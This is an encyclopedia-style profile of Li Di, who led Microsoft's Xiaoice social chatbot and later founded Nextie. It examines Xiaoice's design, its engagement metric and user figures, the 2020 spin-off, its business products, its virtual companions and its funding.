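# Li Di (李笛): from Microsoft's Xiaoice team to chief executive of Xiaoice and founder of Nextie

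## Who Li Di is and how he came to Microsoft

Li Di (李笛) is a Chinese technology executive who led the team behind Xiaoice (小冰), a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. When Microsoft turned the Xiaoice business into a separate company in 2020, Li became its chief executive. He no longer holds that post. In December 2025, he founded the start-up Nextie (明日新程) with former members of the Xiaoice team. 孟 and 吴 (2026) interviewed him as Nextie's founder for the Chinese outlet Cover News in December 2026. Their headline, *明日新程（Nextie）创始人、“小冰之父”李笛*, also calls him "the father of Xiaoice" (小冰之父), a nickname popular with Chinese headline writers.

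Xiaoice is a social chatbot, a program built mainly for conversation and emotional connection, with practical tasks a distant second. It had the character of a teenage girl, and people added it as a contact in apps they already used. Chinese users had been chatting with it for eight years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Vanian's *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (2016) reported that it had 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter, and that the station Dragon TV had made it a weather presenter. Spencer's *Much more than a chatbot* (2018), published on Microsoft's own news site, gave 660 million users worldwide. Chen (2021) gave the same figure nearly three years later, in a report about people like Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing who began a relationship with a Xiaoice chatbot after a bad break-up.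 Since the figure had not changed, it is probably a running total rather than a measure of current use. Synced's *Popular Microsoft Chatbot XiaoIce Gains Independence as a New Company* (2020) has a lower figure of 120 million people a month, from Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI and research. Even the lower figure is a mass audience for casual conversation with software, well before large language models (the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT) made such conversation ordinary.

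### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- Late 2013: Microsoft approves the Xiaoice project in China, by Li's later account.
- 29 May 2014: Xiaoice opens for public testing on WeChat, the messaging app. Tencent, which owns WeChat, throws it out six days later, and by late June it is back on Weibo, as Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun?* (2014) reported at the time.
- Autumn 2018: Li speaks to the press as Microsoft's general manager for Xiaoice.
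- July 2020: Microsoft announces the spin-off, with Li as chief executive and Shum as chairman. Microsoft keeps a stake.
- January 2024: Li is still giving interviews as chief executive.
- 2024: Li loses the post, by his account in a fight over control of the company.
- December 2025: Li presents Nextie in public at a pitch event for start-ups.
- 17 September 2026: Nextie opens its first product, 小团子 (Xiao Tuanzi), to test users. The Xiaoice team had always kept that date as the chatbot's birthday.

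Li almost certainly left Xiaoice in 2024. The main source for his departure is 凤凰网's *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), a long interview by the technology desk of the Phoenix news site. It gives the year as 2024 in the body of the article but 2023 in the summary. In TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di*, dated 11 January, Li is still chief executive and predicts that the dust will settle among Chinese AI models by the first quarter of 2024. According to the Phoenix article, he left after eleven years on the project, which fits a start in late 2013 and a departure in 2024.

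### Creator, team head, chief executive, controlling shareholder

Reporters have credited Li with inventing, founding and running Xiaoice, and with leading the company that owned it. These are different claims, and much of the later trouble is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

The creator of a product is the person who conceived it and made it work, though large software nearly always has several creators. The head of a product team is an employee who decides what the product is for and what goes into it, but may write none of its code. The employer can move the head to another job. A chief executive runs a company day to day, including its hiring and spending, and answers to a board that can dismiss him. A controlling shareholder has enough shares or voting rights to decide what the company does, even if someone else runs it. One person can hold any of these roles without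 the others, and many chief executives did not create anything their company sells.

Li led the Xiaoice team inside Microsoft, as GeekWire reported in July 2020. Microsoft's own site had listed him with a matching title two years earlier. He was chief executive of Xiaoice after the spin-off.

"Creator" is less certain, at least if it means sole creator. The main technical paper on the chatbot, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), has four authors, with Li Di third and Shum fourth. Microsoft's *Like a phone call* identifies the first author, Li Zhou (Zhou is the surname), as the engineering lead for Xiaoice, so different people ran the product and the engineering. Microsoft Bing's *Meet XiaoIce, Cortana’s Little Sister* (2014), which first presented Xiaoice to English readers, credited "a small team of Bing researchers based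 in China" and named none of them.

An earlier claim to the title appeared ten years before the Cover News headline, in the 2016 Nautilus essay *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* by Yongdong Wang, then managing director of Microsoft's Applications and Services Group East Asia. Wang recounts that in 2014 a Chinese newspaper reporter asked Xiaoice why it never got angry at insults, and it replied, "You should ask my father." He explains that the father is the whole group "under my leadership". This doesn't diminish Li's part, but "father of Xiaoice" is best read as "the person who ran it and spoke for it", which the evidence supports well.

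Li told 凤凰网 that he had always considered himself Xiaoice's head and founder, but then found out that he was not its major shareholder and so could not do what he thought right. This is an odd remark from someone who had run the business for a decade. Xiaoice began as a project inside Microsoft, and neither leading a team nor founding such a project brings shares with it. Li founded Nextie in the ordinary sense, by starting the company.

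### Before Microsoft, and his titles there

No dated and attributable source gives Li's education, his work before Microsoft or the year he joined. The Phoenix interviewer described him as just past forty in September 2026. He would have been about thirty, or slightly younger, when the Xiaoice project began, so any earlier career would have been short. The earliest evidence of him at Microsoft is his own account, which places him there in late 2013.

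His titles are better documented, but they appear in many versions. In September 2018, 张's interview for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *微软错失移动时代后 对情感AI与商业的另类反思*, gave his post as 微软(亚洲)互联网工程院副院长, or deputy head (副院长) of Microsoft's internet engineering institute (互联网工程院) for Asia. Chinese uses 院 for institutes, academies, colleges and hospitals, and a 副院长 is the second in command at any of them. English translations therefore vary, and "deputy head of the institute" and "vice president of the Internet Engineering School" are the same post. The second translation can mislead because it suggests the corporate rank of vice president at an American company, which a 副院长 does not hold.

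Seven weeks later Spencer called him "general manager for Xiaoice" in Microsoft's Software and Technology Center of Asia, the institute's English name. This is a separate title from 副院长, or "deputy head", which was his rank in an engineering centre that worked on more than one product. As general manager he was responsible for Xiaoice. He most likely held both positions at once, since the two interviews appeared so close together.

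A third title, "Partner of Products", appears in accounts of the 2020 spin-off. "Partner" at Microsoft is a grade well above the middle of the career ladder and, unlike a partnership in a law firm, does not confer part-ownership. "Products" was Li's line of work, which is consistent with Zhou having had the engineering job. Together, the titles describe a senior product manager with considerable standing in Microsoft's Asian operation. Shum was several steps higher. In 2016, according to Synced, he took over a new AI and research group of about 5,000 people that included the Bing search engine and the voice assistant Cortana.

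### Late 2013

Li recalled how Xiaoice started in his 2026 interview with Phoenix. He said that at the end of 2013, when he was in charge of Bing at Microsoft, everyone was building intelligent voice assistants, much as many people now build chatbots on large language models. His group thought building voice assistants was a mistake. The Xiaoice project won approval late that year under the code name "Social Agent".

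The evidence supports the Bing connection. 张 reported in 2018 that the Xiaoice team also developed the search engine, and Microsoft had said much the same in 2014. The name 小冰 also points to Bing. It means "little ice", but the character for ice is pronounced *bing*, and Wang explained the name as "little Bing". The claim that Li was "in charge of Bing" probably means that he ran the product side of Bing in China, since the search engine was a worldwide product and the Bing people behind Xiaoice were a small group there.

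Evidence from before 2026 also supports his account of the competition. He told 张 that four or five years earlier, nobody in the industry thought an AI should converse simply to keep the conversation going. KrASIA, drawing on a 2020 interview with him, likewise described Xiaoice as a departure from task-focused assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. "Everyone" included his own employer. Microsoft announced Cortana for China in August 2014, under the name Xiao Na, and a month later introduced Xiaoice to English readers as Cortana's little sister.

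The project's starting date is less certain. Microsoft Bing wrote in September 2014 that the team had set to work "this spring" and produced its experiment "over the course of a few weeks". KrASIA also dates the start to 2014, some months after the late 2013 date Li gave. Both could be right, since Li used the word 立项, which refers to the formal go-ahead for a project, and months can pass between a go-ahead and the first working version. But Microsoft's post dates Xiaoice's arrival on Chinese social platforms to July, although Global Voices had already counted more than 400,000 Weibo followers on 26 June. The post also omits the embarrassing first launch on WeChat in May and the expulsion that followed. It is therefore poor evidence against an earlier start, and late 2013 remains the better date.

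Li is the only source for the code name "Social Agent". In 2014 Microsoft's public term for Xiaoice was "social assistant", and the term in the 2020 paper was "social chatbot". By 2026 "agent" had become the industry's favourite word, used for AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and a product of Li's made up of several such agents went out to testers the day the interview appeared. He also said his team had believed in 2013 that AI would take the form of agents, and that these agents would behave as groups. His account may be accurate, since computer scientists were using the word "agent" long before then and "Social Agent" is a plausible name for a chatbot that makes friends. Still, this is the part of his story most likely to be shaped by hindsight.

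In 2018 he had explained the idea more concretely. He told 张 that people typing queries into Bing did not just ask for facts. Someone looking up the height of the basketball player Yao Ming might add "so tall!" to the search. Microsoft had been discarding such remarks as noise, but the team saw them as a record of how people talk when they feel something. Li did not mention agents in this version, and neither did other people at Microsoft when they gave their reasons. The company's 2014 announcement cited Alan Turing's question of whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, told the conference that Vanian covered in 2016 that Xiaoice was a way to understand what people mean when they communicate. These explanations are compatible, and a search marketer, a research chief and a product manager could each be expected to prefer his own.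 Only Li's 2018 explanation starts from something the team had seen in its own work.

Xiaoice was on WeChat by the end of May 2014. According to Wang, users invited it into 1.5 million group chats in the first 72 hours.

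## Building Xiaoice inside Microsoft, 2013 to 2020

The program that people invited into those group chats in 2014 was close to a search engine for replies. Wang explained in Nautilus that when two people chat, others have probably had a similar conversation already, so the job is to find it. The team added a great deal to the program over the next four years, and Zhou and colleagues describe the result in the paper that Li Di co-wrote. All four authors worked for Microsoft, and nearly all their figures come from Microsoft's own logs, so the paper is a better guide to what the team wanted to build than to how well it worked.

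### Emotional skill first

The aim was to build an AI companion with which people would form lasting emotional ties. Zhou and colleagues thought this needed two kinds of ability, which they loosely call IQ and EQ. IQ covers knowledge, memory, understanding language and images, and some 230 separate skills, from recommending restaurants to telling stories. EQ, or emotional quotient, means recognising what a user feels, following how the feeling changes and finding a reply that suits that person.

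Li put EQ first. He told Spencer in 2018 that the team had deliberately thrown away early data from people who wanted facts or simple commands, and kept whatever would help build a personality. Some users disliked this, but many others stayed. He told 张 the same year that there would have been no need to explore EQ if the AI had been clever enough, but it wasn't. Li also had a business reason. In an earlier interview with 张, he and the chief architect, Li Zhou, said they hoped Xiaoice's special relationship with people would bring in distinctive, good-quality data.

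Xiaoice's personality was that of an 18-year-old girl, reliable, affectionate and funny. According to Zhou and colleagues, the team examined the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether the chats contained swearing, bullying or improper requests. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so the team modelled Xiaoice on them. Spencer heard a different account, in which the character started at 16, the team raised her age as she took on new "jobs", and fans voted to keep her at 18. The World of Chinese's *Love Bytes* (2021) reported that most of Xiaoice's users, by contrast, were young men, with the largest share on lower incomes.

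### How the program chose a reply

Zhou and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. At each step, the chatbot responds to the current situation, or state, with an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice. The best action leads to the most reward over the whole sequence, even if another would bring a larger reward immediately. For example, a chatbot that answers "I don't understand, what do you mean?" will often get one more message from the user, but people soon tire of it and leave.

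In Xiaoice's case the state, *s*, is a summary of the conversation so far. A rule called the policy, π, turns the state into an action, *a* = π(*s*). The reward comes from the user's responses. If each turn earns one point, the total for a conversation is its length, and the best policy is the one that produces the longest conversations on average.

The policy has two levels, and the upper one selects a skill. Ordinary text goes to Core Chat, the general conversation engine, while a photograph goes to a module that comments on images. A very unhappy message can trigger a comforting skill, and a question about the weather triggers the weather skill. If several skills fit, the program compares confidence scores and preset priorities, and it tends to finish the skill already running before starting another. In one example, a casual chat moves to music at the fourth turn, a song recommendation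 follows at the fifteenth, and by the eighteenth Xiaoice is helping to book a concert ticket.

The upper level also changes the subject. A classifier detects signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", and replies that merely repeat the user's words. A second model then ranks possible topics by freshness, popularity, relevance, the user's interests and how often other people have accepted them. Over a month, the team compared users with and without this feature and found that it added half a turn to the average Core Chat conversation.

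The lower level picks the words. The program first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense alone, for example by changing "him" to "Ashin" if the two have been discussing the singer Ashin. Classifiers then label the topic, the user's intention, the opinion expressed and the emotion (one of five types). If the program can identify the user, it adds a profile with age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. All this goes into a list, *e_Q*. A matching list, *e_R*, describes the reply the program should look for, including its tone and its fit with the 18-year-old's character.

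Candidate replies come from three places:

- A database of past exchanges, some from the internet and many from Xiaoice's own chats. By May 2018 Xiaoice and its users had produced more than 30 billion pairs of messages, and 70% of its replies came from its own earlier conversations.
- A neural network, which writes new replies word by word. The two lists enter it at every word, combined as *v* = σ(*W_Q*ᵀ*e_Q* + *W_R*ᵀ*e_R*). The *W* terms are weights that the network learns, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1.
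- Sentences from public lectures and news reports, useful for subjects that the database covers poorly.

A ranking model scores the candidates for relevance, coherence and how closely they match *e_R*. The program then chooses at random among those scoring above a threshold, which is one reason the same question could get different answers at different times.

People scored replies to train the ranking model. They gave 0 to a reply likely to end the conversation, 1 to one that would keep it going and 2 to one that would "drive" it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user has a stomach ache. "Exercise is good for your health" scored 0, and asking whether the user had been drinking hot water scored 1. An invitation to come and chat as a distraction scored 2, although it did not address the stomach ache.

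Even when the program combined the first two of these sources, its replies were often poor. Zhou and colleagues had three judges rate the replies in 4,000 conversations. The judges gave a score of 0 to 23% of replies when the system combined the database with the neural network, 35% when it used the database alone, and 67% when it used only the neural network, the component most like a modern chatbot.

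Many of Xiaoice's upper-level triggers were keyword rules, and people wrote most of its specialised skills by hand, so the system did not learn its whole strategy from rewards, even though the mathematics might suggest it did. Near its end, the paper says that the framework gave the developers useful guidelines but that its value for building the system "remains to be proved".

### Conversation-turns per session

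The team judged its work by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in one conversation. A turn is a user's message plus Xiaoice's reply. Three sessions of 10, 23 and 36 turns give a CPS of 23, but so do sessions of 2, 2 and 65 turns, so it's impossible to tell from CPS alone whether most people talked for a while or a few talked for hours.

Xiaoice's reported CPS was also 23. Zhou and colleagues calculated it by averaging across the conversations of millions of users, typically over one to six months. Li told Zhang that a 23-turn conversation would not fit on a single sheet of A4.

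The version history that Zhou and colleagues give runs to six generations:

| Generation | Launch | New markets | CPS | Users | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | China | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat with retrieved replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | None | 7 | 5 million | More platforms, answers from Bing |
| 3 | August 2015 | Japan | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | United States | 23 | 150 million | Live vision, characters for other companies |
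| 5 | August 2017 | India, Indonesia | 23 | 500 million | Neural replies, phone-style voice, poems and songs |
| 6 | July 2018 | None | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models, smart-home control |

The big jump came with the third generation, when users could send pictures and speak. In a separate test, image comments doubled the CPS of conversations that contained images. Wang was already quoting an average of 23 in January 2016, so the third generation may have reached that figure before the fourth came out. The average stopped rising after 2016, even though the neural network arrived in 2017 and the empathy models in 2018. Zhou and colleagues argue that skills such as switching off a lamp finish quickly and drag the average down, so holding it at 23 was an achievement. That may be right, but when they tested the empathy module on Weibo users, they found no significant change in CPS. They point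 instead to a rise in active users from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but give no figure for similar users who did not have the module.

The team's comparisons with other conversations also need some care. Digital assistants scored between 1 and 3, but people mostly use them for short tasks such as setting a timer. The best systems in Amazon's Alexa competition for social chatbots, a fairer comparison, reached 14.6. Conversations between people scored 9 in the team's own user study, but the paper gives no details of that study. On this basis, its summary describes Xiaoice's average as significantly higher than that of human conversations. The average was higher if the study was sound, but a longer conversation isn't necessarily better, since people often message a friend just to arrange lunch.

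### From Beijing to Japan

Microsoft first took the chatbot abroad in August 2015, launching it in Japan as Rinna on the messaging service LINE. Zhou and colleagues explain that the team designed a separate personality for each region and platform. Microsoft also used Rinna to test a way to make money. When the chatbot detected a need during a conversation, it could send the user a grocery coupon. Zhou and colleagues report that far more people acted on these coupons than on those from ordinary channels, but they do not discuss whether a chatbot that people confide in should be used to sell them things.

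The Chinese product meanwhile became a toolkit that other companies used to build their own characters. By 2018 it powered more than 60,000 official accounts, including customer-service bots. That April, Microsoft announced "full duplex" voice, which let Xiaoice listen and speak at the same time, as on a telephone, so users no longer had to repeat its name before every remark.

At the launch of the sixth generation in Beijing that July, the team showed Xiaoice's face for the first time, as a dancing hologram. Zhang asked whether this was a gimmick. Li compared his team to a company that makes phone screens before phones exist, and so has to build the first phone to show customers what a screen is for. The hologram was a sample, and he expected the business to come from thousands of characters for games, films and record companies.

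### Attachment and over-use

A measure that rewards long conversations may also reward dependence. Someone who chats for half an hour for fun counts the same as someone who does so because they have no one else to talk to. The paper's solution is to measure over the long term, because tricks that stretch one conversation will put people off over several months and lower the average. This works well against dull, evasive replies but doesn't help with dependence, since a dependent user comes back every day and raises both the average and the number of active users.

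Zhou and colleagues open their paper with the case of a man who began by trying out Xiaoice's functions and within two weeks was talking about manga. After seven weeks he was chatting almost daily. By the 71st session, about nine weeks in, Xiaoice was his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. The researchers present this as a success, and perhaps it was, but they give no information about the rest of his life.

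In their section on ethics, they warn that Xiaoice's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They write that users should stay in control unless they seem likely to harm themselves or others. If someone starts a long session at two in the morning, Xiaoice might suggest going to bed. They also insist that Xiaoice can never replace a human companion and that nobody should be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. Wang had been more relaxed about this in Nautilus, where he reported with some pride that many people took ten minutes to realise that Xiaoice wasn't human.

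The only firm limit in the paper is a 30-minute timeout on each session, "for the sake of the user's health". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of record conversations. The longest, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about four a minute. The team says it checked with the users that no other bot was involved. The timeout may have been added later, or it may end a session only after a period of silence. The paper gives no data on whether the safeguards reduced over-use.

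Evidence that the chats helped people is thin too. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), an earlier paper that Li Di also co-wrote, mentions in general terms feedback from users who felt more positive and better supported, but gives no figures.

In his statements at the time, Li spoke warmly about users' attachment to Xiaoice and did not mention its risks. He told Spencer that people treated Xiaoice "as if she were human, like a friend", and that this had been a goal. They talked to it about family, work, health, boyfriends and girlfriends. "It can get very personal," he said, and he called the data from such emotional connections very valuable. The team had set aside a room in its Beijing office for gifts and love letters from fans. Li told 张 that Xiaoice could never be a virtual idol, because idols must keep their distance from fans and Xiaoice talked to everyone.

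Outside critics became more prominent after the spin-off. Danit Gal, an AI ethics specialist at Cambridge, told Chen in 2021 that users "trick" themselves into believing that a system without feelings returns theirs. Sixth Tone reported similar worries about vulnerable people and their privacy. It met a disabled man in Hebei province who could call Xiaoice from a speaker in his bedroom. Microsoft's team had already described the same risk in a paper but kept conversation length as its main target.

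### What the 660 million counted

Zhou and colleagues define Microsoft's figure of 660 million as "active users (i.e., subscribed users)", a parenthesis that most later reports omitted. The figure is a running total of sign-ups since 2014, across five countries and more than 40 platforms. They don't explain whether somebody who added Xiaoice on two platforms counts twice, or whether the total includes followers of other companies' characters. Including those followers would help to explain the jump from 20 million to 150 million in the year after those characters began to appear.

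Other figures from 2018 differ widely. In April Microsoft reported more than 200 million users in Asia. Soo's *Microsoft’s AI bot writes poetry, hosts a TV show and can converse*, which covered a demonstration of the same voice feature, reported 500 million "friends" in China. In November Spencer opened with the 660 million but ended with Shum's figure of 100 million friends, which is close to his other figure of 120 million a month. The best estimate of Xiaoice's actual users is probably somewhat over 100 million.

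### Who created Xiaoice

Li shares the nickname "father of Xiaoice" with Eric Jing. Sun (2024), in *Former Baidu Executive Launches MainFunc AI Company with $60 Million Seed Round*, uses it for Jing, who oversaw the development of Bing for Asia and won praise for his part in creating the chatbot. Jing joined the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014, so he can have had little involvement after the first versions. The earlier interview by 张 also has "the father of Microsoft Xiaoice" in its headline, but it is with two men, Li as global head and Zhou as global chief architect.

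Zhou has the strongest claim to credit for the engineering. In Microsoft's article on full duplex voice, he explains the technology, while Li comments on how relaxed it makes people feel. The order of names on the paper is weak evidence by itself, since Microsoft's record of the 2018 version lists Shum first and Zhou last.

Much of the science came from Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research. He had co-written the earlier work behind several of Xiaoice's parts, including the ranking method, the model that compares the meanings of sentences and the neural network that keeps a character consistent. (The "Li" whom the paper cites for that network is Jiwei Li, not Li Di.) According to a Microsoft staff profile, Can Xu built core models for Xiaoice's fifth, sixth and eighth generations and for Rinna. Zhou and colleagues also thank the whole Xiaoice team and many people at Microsoft's research laboratory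 in Asia.

Li's contribution was the direction of the product. Microsoft's articles quote him on what Xiaoice was for and how people took to it, and Spencer credits him and his team with doing what other chatbot designers were not. Li was less alone in this than he suggested when he said that nobody else thought of AI conversation in this way. The paper describes SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002 made purely for chat, as an inspiration and as the benchmark for Xiaoice's first generation. But SimSimi was a small company's toy, while Li persuaded one of the world's largest software firms to spend years on a chatbot for small talk. He has a fair claim to be one of Xiaoice's creators, alongside Zhou, Gao and probably Jing.

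## Chief executive of the independent Xiaoice company, 2020 to 2024

Microsoft announced on 13 July 2020 that it would turn Xiaoice into an independent company, with Li Di as chief executive and Harry Shum as chairman. Microsoft would keep "an investment interest" in the new company and license all the Xiaoice technologies to it (Microsoft, 2020). Under the licence, Microsoft would still own the technology that Li was to sell. The new company would keep the brand and serve customers in China, Japan and Indonesia, and Chen Zhan would be general manager of its Japanese subsidiary (Microsoft, 2020).

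Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported details Microsoft had left out: Microsoft's share would be small, about 130 to 140 full-time staff would lose their jobs, and the new company would keep 50 to 60 people in China and 10 in Japan. Global Times' *Microsoft divests Xiaoice amid China-US tech contest* (2020), citing Caixin, put the existing team at nearly 200, which is consistent with those figures, but said "dozens" of people would join in Japan, not 10. If Caixin's numbers were right, the team Li led shrank by about two thirds, from about 200 people to 60 or 70.

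Neither Microsoft nor Caixin mentioned any shares for Li, and Shum chaired the board that could dismiss him.

### Harry Shum and Chen Zhan

Shum was far better known than Li. He joined Microsoft Research in 1996 with a doctorate in robotics, ran its Beijing laboratory from 2004 and took charge of product development for Bing in 2007. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that he would leave after 23 years. According to Caixin's *Microsoft AI Chief Harry Shum Resigns* (2019), he would keep advising the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates. GeekWire gave his last day as 1 February 2020, less than six months before he became Xiaoice's chairman-designate. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Deep Echo, translated by KrASIA (2020), Li said that Shum took the post at Microsoft's invitation.

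Shum had already run the division behind the chatbot and co-written both papers that carry Li's name. In a talk to investors shortly before he left Microsoft, he called Xiaoice's average of 23 turns "a stunning number", as Synced reported. He was also active as chairman. In November 2020 he explained the company's first fundraising and a new partnership under which Microsoft would provide cloud computing and introduce clients, according to Jia (2020), in *China’s Xiaoice Chatbot Business Set to Raise ‘Hundreds of Million Yuan’*.

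Much less is known about Chen Zhan. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Spin Out Xiaoice to Advance Chinese Chatbot Business* reported that Chen would "continue" to head Rinna, the Japanese version of Xiaoice, so Chen must have had the job before the split. The Japanese company, rinna (2022), gives June 2020 as its founding date, a month before Microsoft's announcement. By late 2022 it was preparing to launch a chatbot-building service for small businesses in Jakarta. Chen probably stayed in charge for years, because a later press release, which appears in English as BabyTech.jp's *Kopel launches "Kopeln Home," an AI dialogue service implementing rinna's LLM*, names the chief executive as "Jean 'Cliff' Chen", most likely a machine translation of the same name.

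### Why Microsoft let Xiaoice go

Microsoft said it wanted to speed up "local innovation and commercialization" and to provide the custom services that clients kept requesting. Li gave a similar explanation, telling Deep Echo that his team had always envied the way Chinese companies won customers with advertising and promotions, methods Xiaoice had never tried. It had earned more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) without its own sales team. He said a large company had given it useful support but could not match the speed of an independent team.

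The job cuts don't fit well with this, since a business trying to grow quickly doesn't usually start by losing two thirds of its staff. Lu Yanxia, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Caixin that it was still unclear why Microsoft had given up Xiaoice, although she expected the company to gain from better Chinese dialect skills and more clients in traditional industries. Liu Dingding, an independent analyst in Beijing, largely accepted Microsoft's reasons and told Global Times that Microsoft had no intention of abandoning China. Synced mentioned some American analysts who saw the spin-off as another step in Microsoft's move from consumer products to business products.

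Politics probably contributed to the split too. Caixin reported a belief that poor relations between China and the United States had hastened it, and KrASIA's *Microsoft’s Xiaoice chatbot to become its own company in China* also cited the pandemic. Xiaoice had been a risky product for a foreign company to run in China. Tencent removed it from the messaging app QQ in 2017 after it told a user that its "Chinese dream" was to go to America. In 2019, Tencent removed it from WeChat without giving a reason. The American and Indian versions also closed that year.

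This looks like a retreat by Microsoft. Its consumer chatbot had modest income and a history of trouble with censors, and it kept a small stake in case the business did well. Li's reasons may still have been sincere, since a Chinese start-up could hire salespeople and tailor products for a Chinese bank or property developer with fewer approvals from abroad.

### Selling to businesses

In November 2022, Li said that most of Xiaoice's revenue came from businesses because they had clearer needs than consumers (TMTPost, *Xiaoice Completes $138 Million Financing*, 2022). One of its oldest business products was financial text. Li described the company's work for Wind Information, a financial data provider, with an example (Ma, *'Adult' Xiaoice, MS to flex AI muscles*, 2020). At ten in the morning, 100 listed companies might publish announcements of more than 100 pages each. Covering them all at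 once would take an enormous staff, who would then have little to do for the rest of the day. Software can summarise the announcements when they all arrive and costs little when idle.

This is a sensible use of AI, but the company's market share claims are inconsistent, with the same 90 percent figure applied to different things. Shum spoke of earnings summaries for 90 percent of Chinese companies. KrASIA cited a 2018 Microsoft claim that 90 percent of traders at Chinese financial institutions used Xiaoice's summaries, while in Ma's article 90 percent is the share of investors that Wind reaches. In January 2024 Li told TMTPost that Xiaoice had developed 90 percent of all financial text generation in China. The Wind version is the most believable, since a single contract with Wind, a dominant data provider, could put the summaries in front of nearly every trader.

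The company also sold "AI beings", its name for virtual people with a face, a voice and a job. The best known was Cui Xiaopan, who looked like a young woman and emailed employees of the property developer Vanke about unpaid bills. Vanke's own staff built her with Xiaoice's tools, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Company Names AI Debt Collector Employee of the Year*. Vanke named her its best new employee of 2021. Ma (2022), in *AI employees 'reliable, stable and indefatigable'*, reported that she resolved 91.44 percent of her cases, a figure that came from Vanke's chairman, and that people thought her human appearance had helped. Neither article gives a success rate for ordinary automatic reminders, so how much her appearance helped is unknown.

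Other AI beings read the news for National Business Daily and coached winter athletes. Some of Xiaoice's business came from its own investors, which makes it weaker evidence of demand than orders from unrelated customers. NetEase, an investor since 2020, developed music software with Xiaoice. Sequoia China, an investment firm, had a virtual analyst called Hóng and, according to people close to Xiaoice, invested in the company in 2022.

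### Companions and paid clones

From August 2020, consumers could design their own virtual boyfriend or girlfriend. By early 2022 the company had moved these partners to a new app, Xiaoice Island, and counted 17 million of them. This is the number of characters, not users, and one person could presumably create several.

As chief executive, Li spoke more directly about lonely users than he had at Microsoft. In Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, he said that three quarters of Xiaoice's Chinese users were male and about 15 percent elderly, and that most came from smaller, less developed places. "If our social environment were perfect, then Xiaoice wouldn't exist," he said. He described the virtual partners as a "rebound", a support for people still looking for a human partner. Users interviewed by Sixth Tone saw it differently, and one hoped that Xiaoice would some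 day hold his hand. The article also says that Li joined Microsoft's search centre in Asia in 2013 and credits him with the idea for Xiaoice's "empathic" design, but gives no source for either detail.

Li told Chen that use peaked between 11 at night and 1 in the morning, and that Xiaoice was "always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling". Chen also interviewed Laura, a 20-year-old student who took months to accept that her virtual boyfriend was not a real person. Li agreed that users commonly suspected a human was behind the chatbot, and said this was a sign of how well it could imitate one. But in their paper, Li, Zhou and colleagues had insisted that nobody should be confused about whether Xiaoice was human.

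After the removal from WeChat, the team built what Li called "an enormous filter system", which made Xiaoice "dumber" and steered it away from sex and politics. The filter also checked for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, and users who had just been through a break-up would get supportive messages for several days. But Li did not want the chatbot to become "a moral guardian". Shen Hong of Carnegie Mellon University asked Sixth Tone how it should then answer a man who expresses hatred of women after a rejection. Li's position, that Xiaoice should avoid giving offence and leave the teaching to others, doesn't specify a reply.

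Critics also worried about the privacy of what users confided. Li said that the company stored names separately from conversations and that nobody inside or outside it could read the records of its emotional screening. Chen Jing of Nanjing University was more concerned about dependence, which she thought left vulnerable people open to exploitation. Some fans already felt exploited and resented the filter. One asked Sixth Tone to tell Li, "You made money from us."

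In May 2023 the company announced AI clones of celebrities and online influencers. *China’s AI Stocks Surge After Xiaoice Launches First Clones* (Liao, 2023) reported that the company needed as little as three minutes of data to copy a person's voice, looks and personality, and that the person could offer the clone to fans free or for a fee. The company limited the first batch to 300 clones and kept them inside its own app to prevent abuse. TechNode's *Xiaoice announces first batch of operational AI clones* (2023) reported that more would be released every Thursday. Shares in two other Chinese firms linked to cloning rose by their daily limits.

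Global Times' *Online avatar actualized, providing emotional connection but with potential uncanny risks* (2023) put the price to fans at less than a dollar. In the same article, Wang Chao, who founded a Beijing think tank, predicted that interest would fade because people want real contact. In January 2024 TMTPost reported more encouraging figures from the company, with 800,000 creators and the top ones earning more than 100,000 yuan a month and a million a year. But the clones had been running for only about seven months, so the annual figure must be a projection. It also covers the earnings of a few stars, not the company's own revenue.

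### Funding and valuation

| Date | Investors | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | NetEase, Northern Light | "Hundreds of million yuan" (company; round close to completion) | About $700 million (one prospective investor) |
| July 2021 | Hillhouse, GGV, IDG, 5Y, Northern Light, NetEase | More than 500 million yuan, or $77 million (Li) | Over $1 billion (company) |
| November 2022 | Sequoia and some earlier investors (people close to the company) | 1 billion yuan, or $138 million (company) | About $2 billion (people close to the company) |

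Sources differ on how much the 2021 round raised. Ding (2021), in *Chatbot Xiaoice Completes Hillhouse-Led Funding Round*, noted that the company's announcement gave no amount. Zhang (2021), in *Chinese AI Platform Xiaoice Banks USD1 Billion in Series A Fundraiser*, reported that the round raised a billion dollars, almost certainly confusing the amount with the company's valuation. Li's figure of 500 million yuan comes from an interview summarised in Pandaily's *China VC Weekly*. He also said he hoped to take the company public one day. Jia (2022), in *AI Startup Xiaoice Raises $138.4 Million in Third-Round Funding*, wrote that the last round had doubled the company's value.

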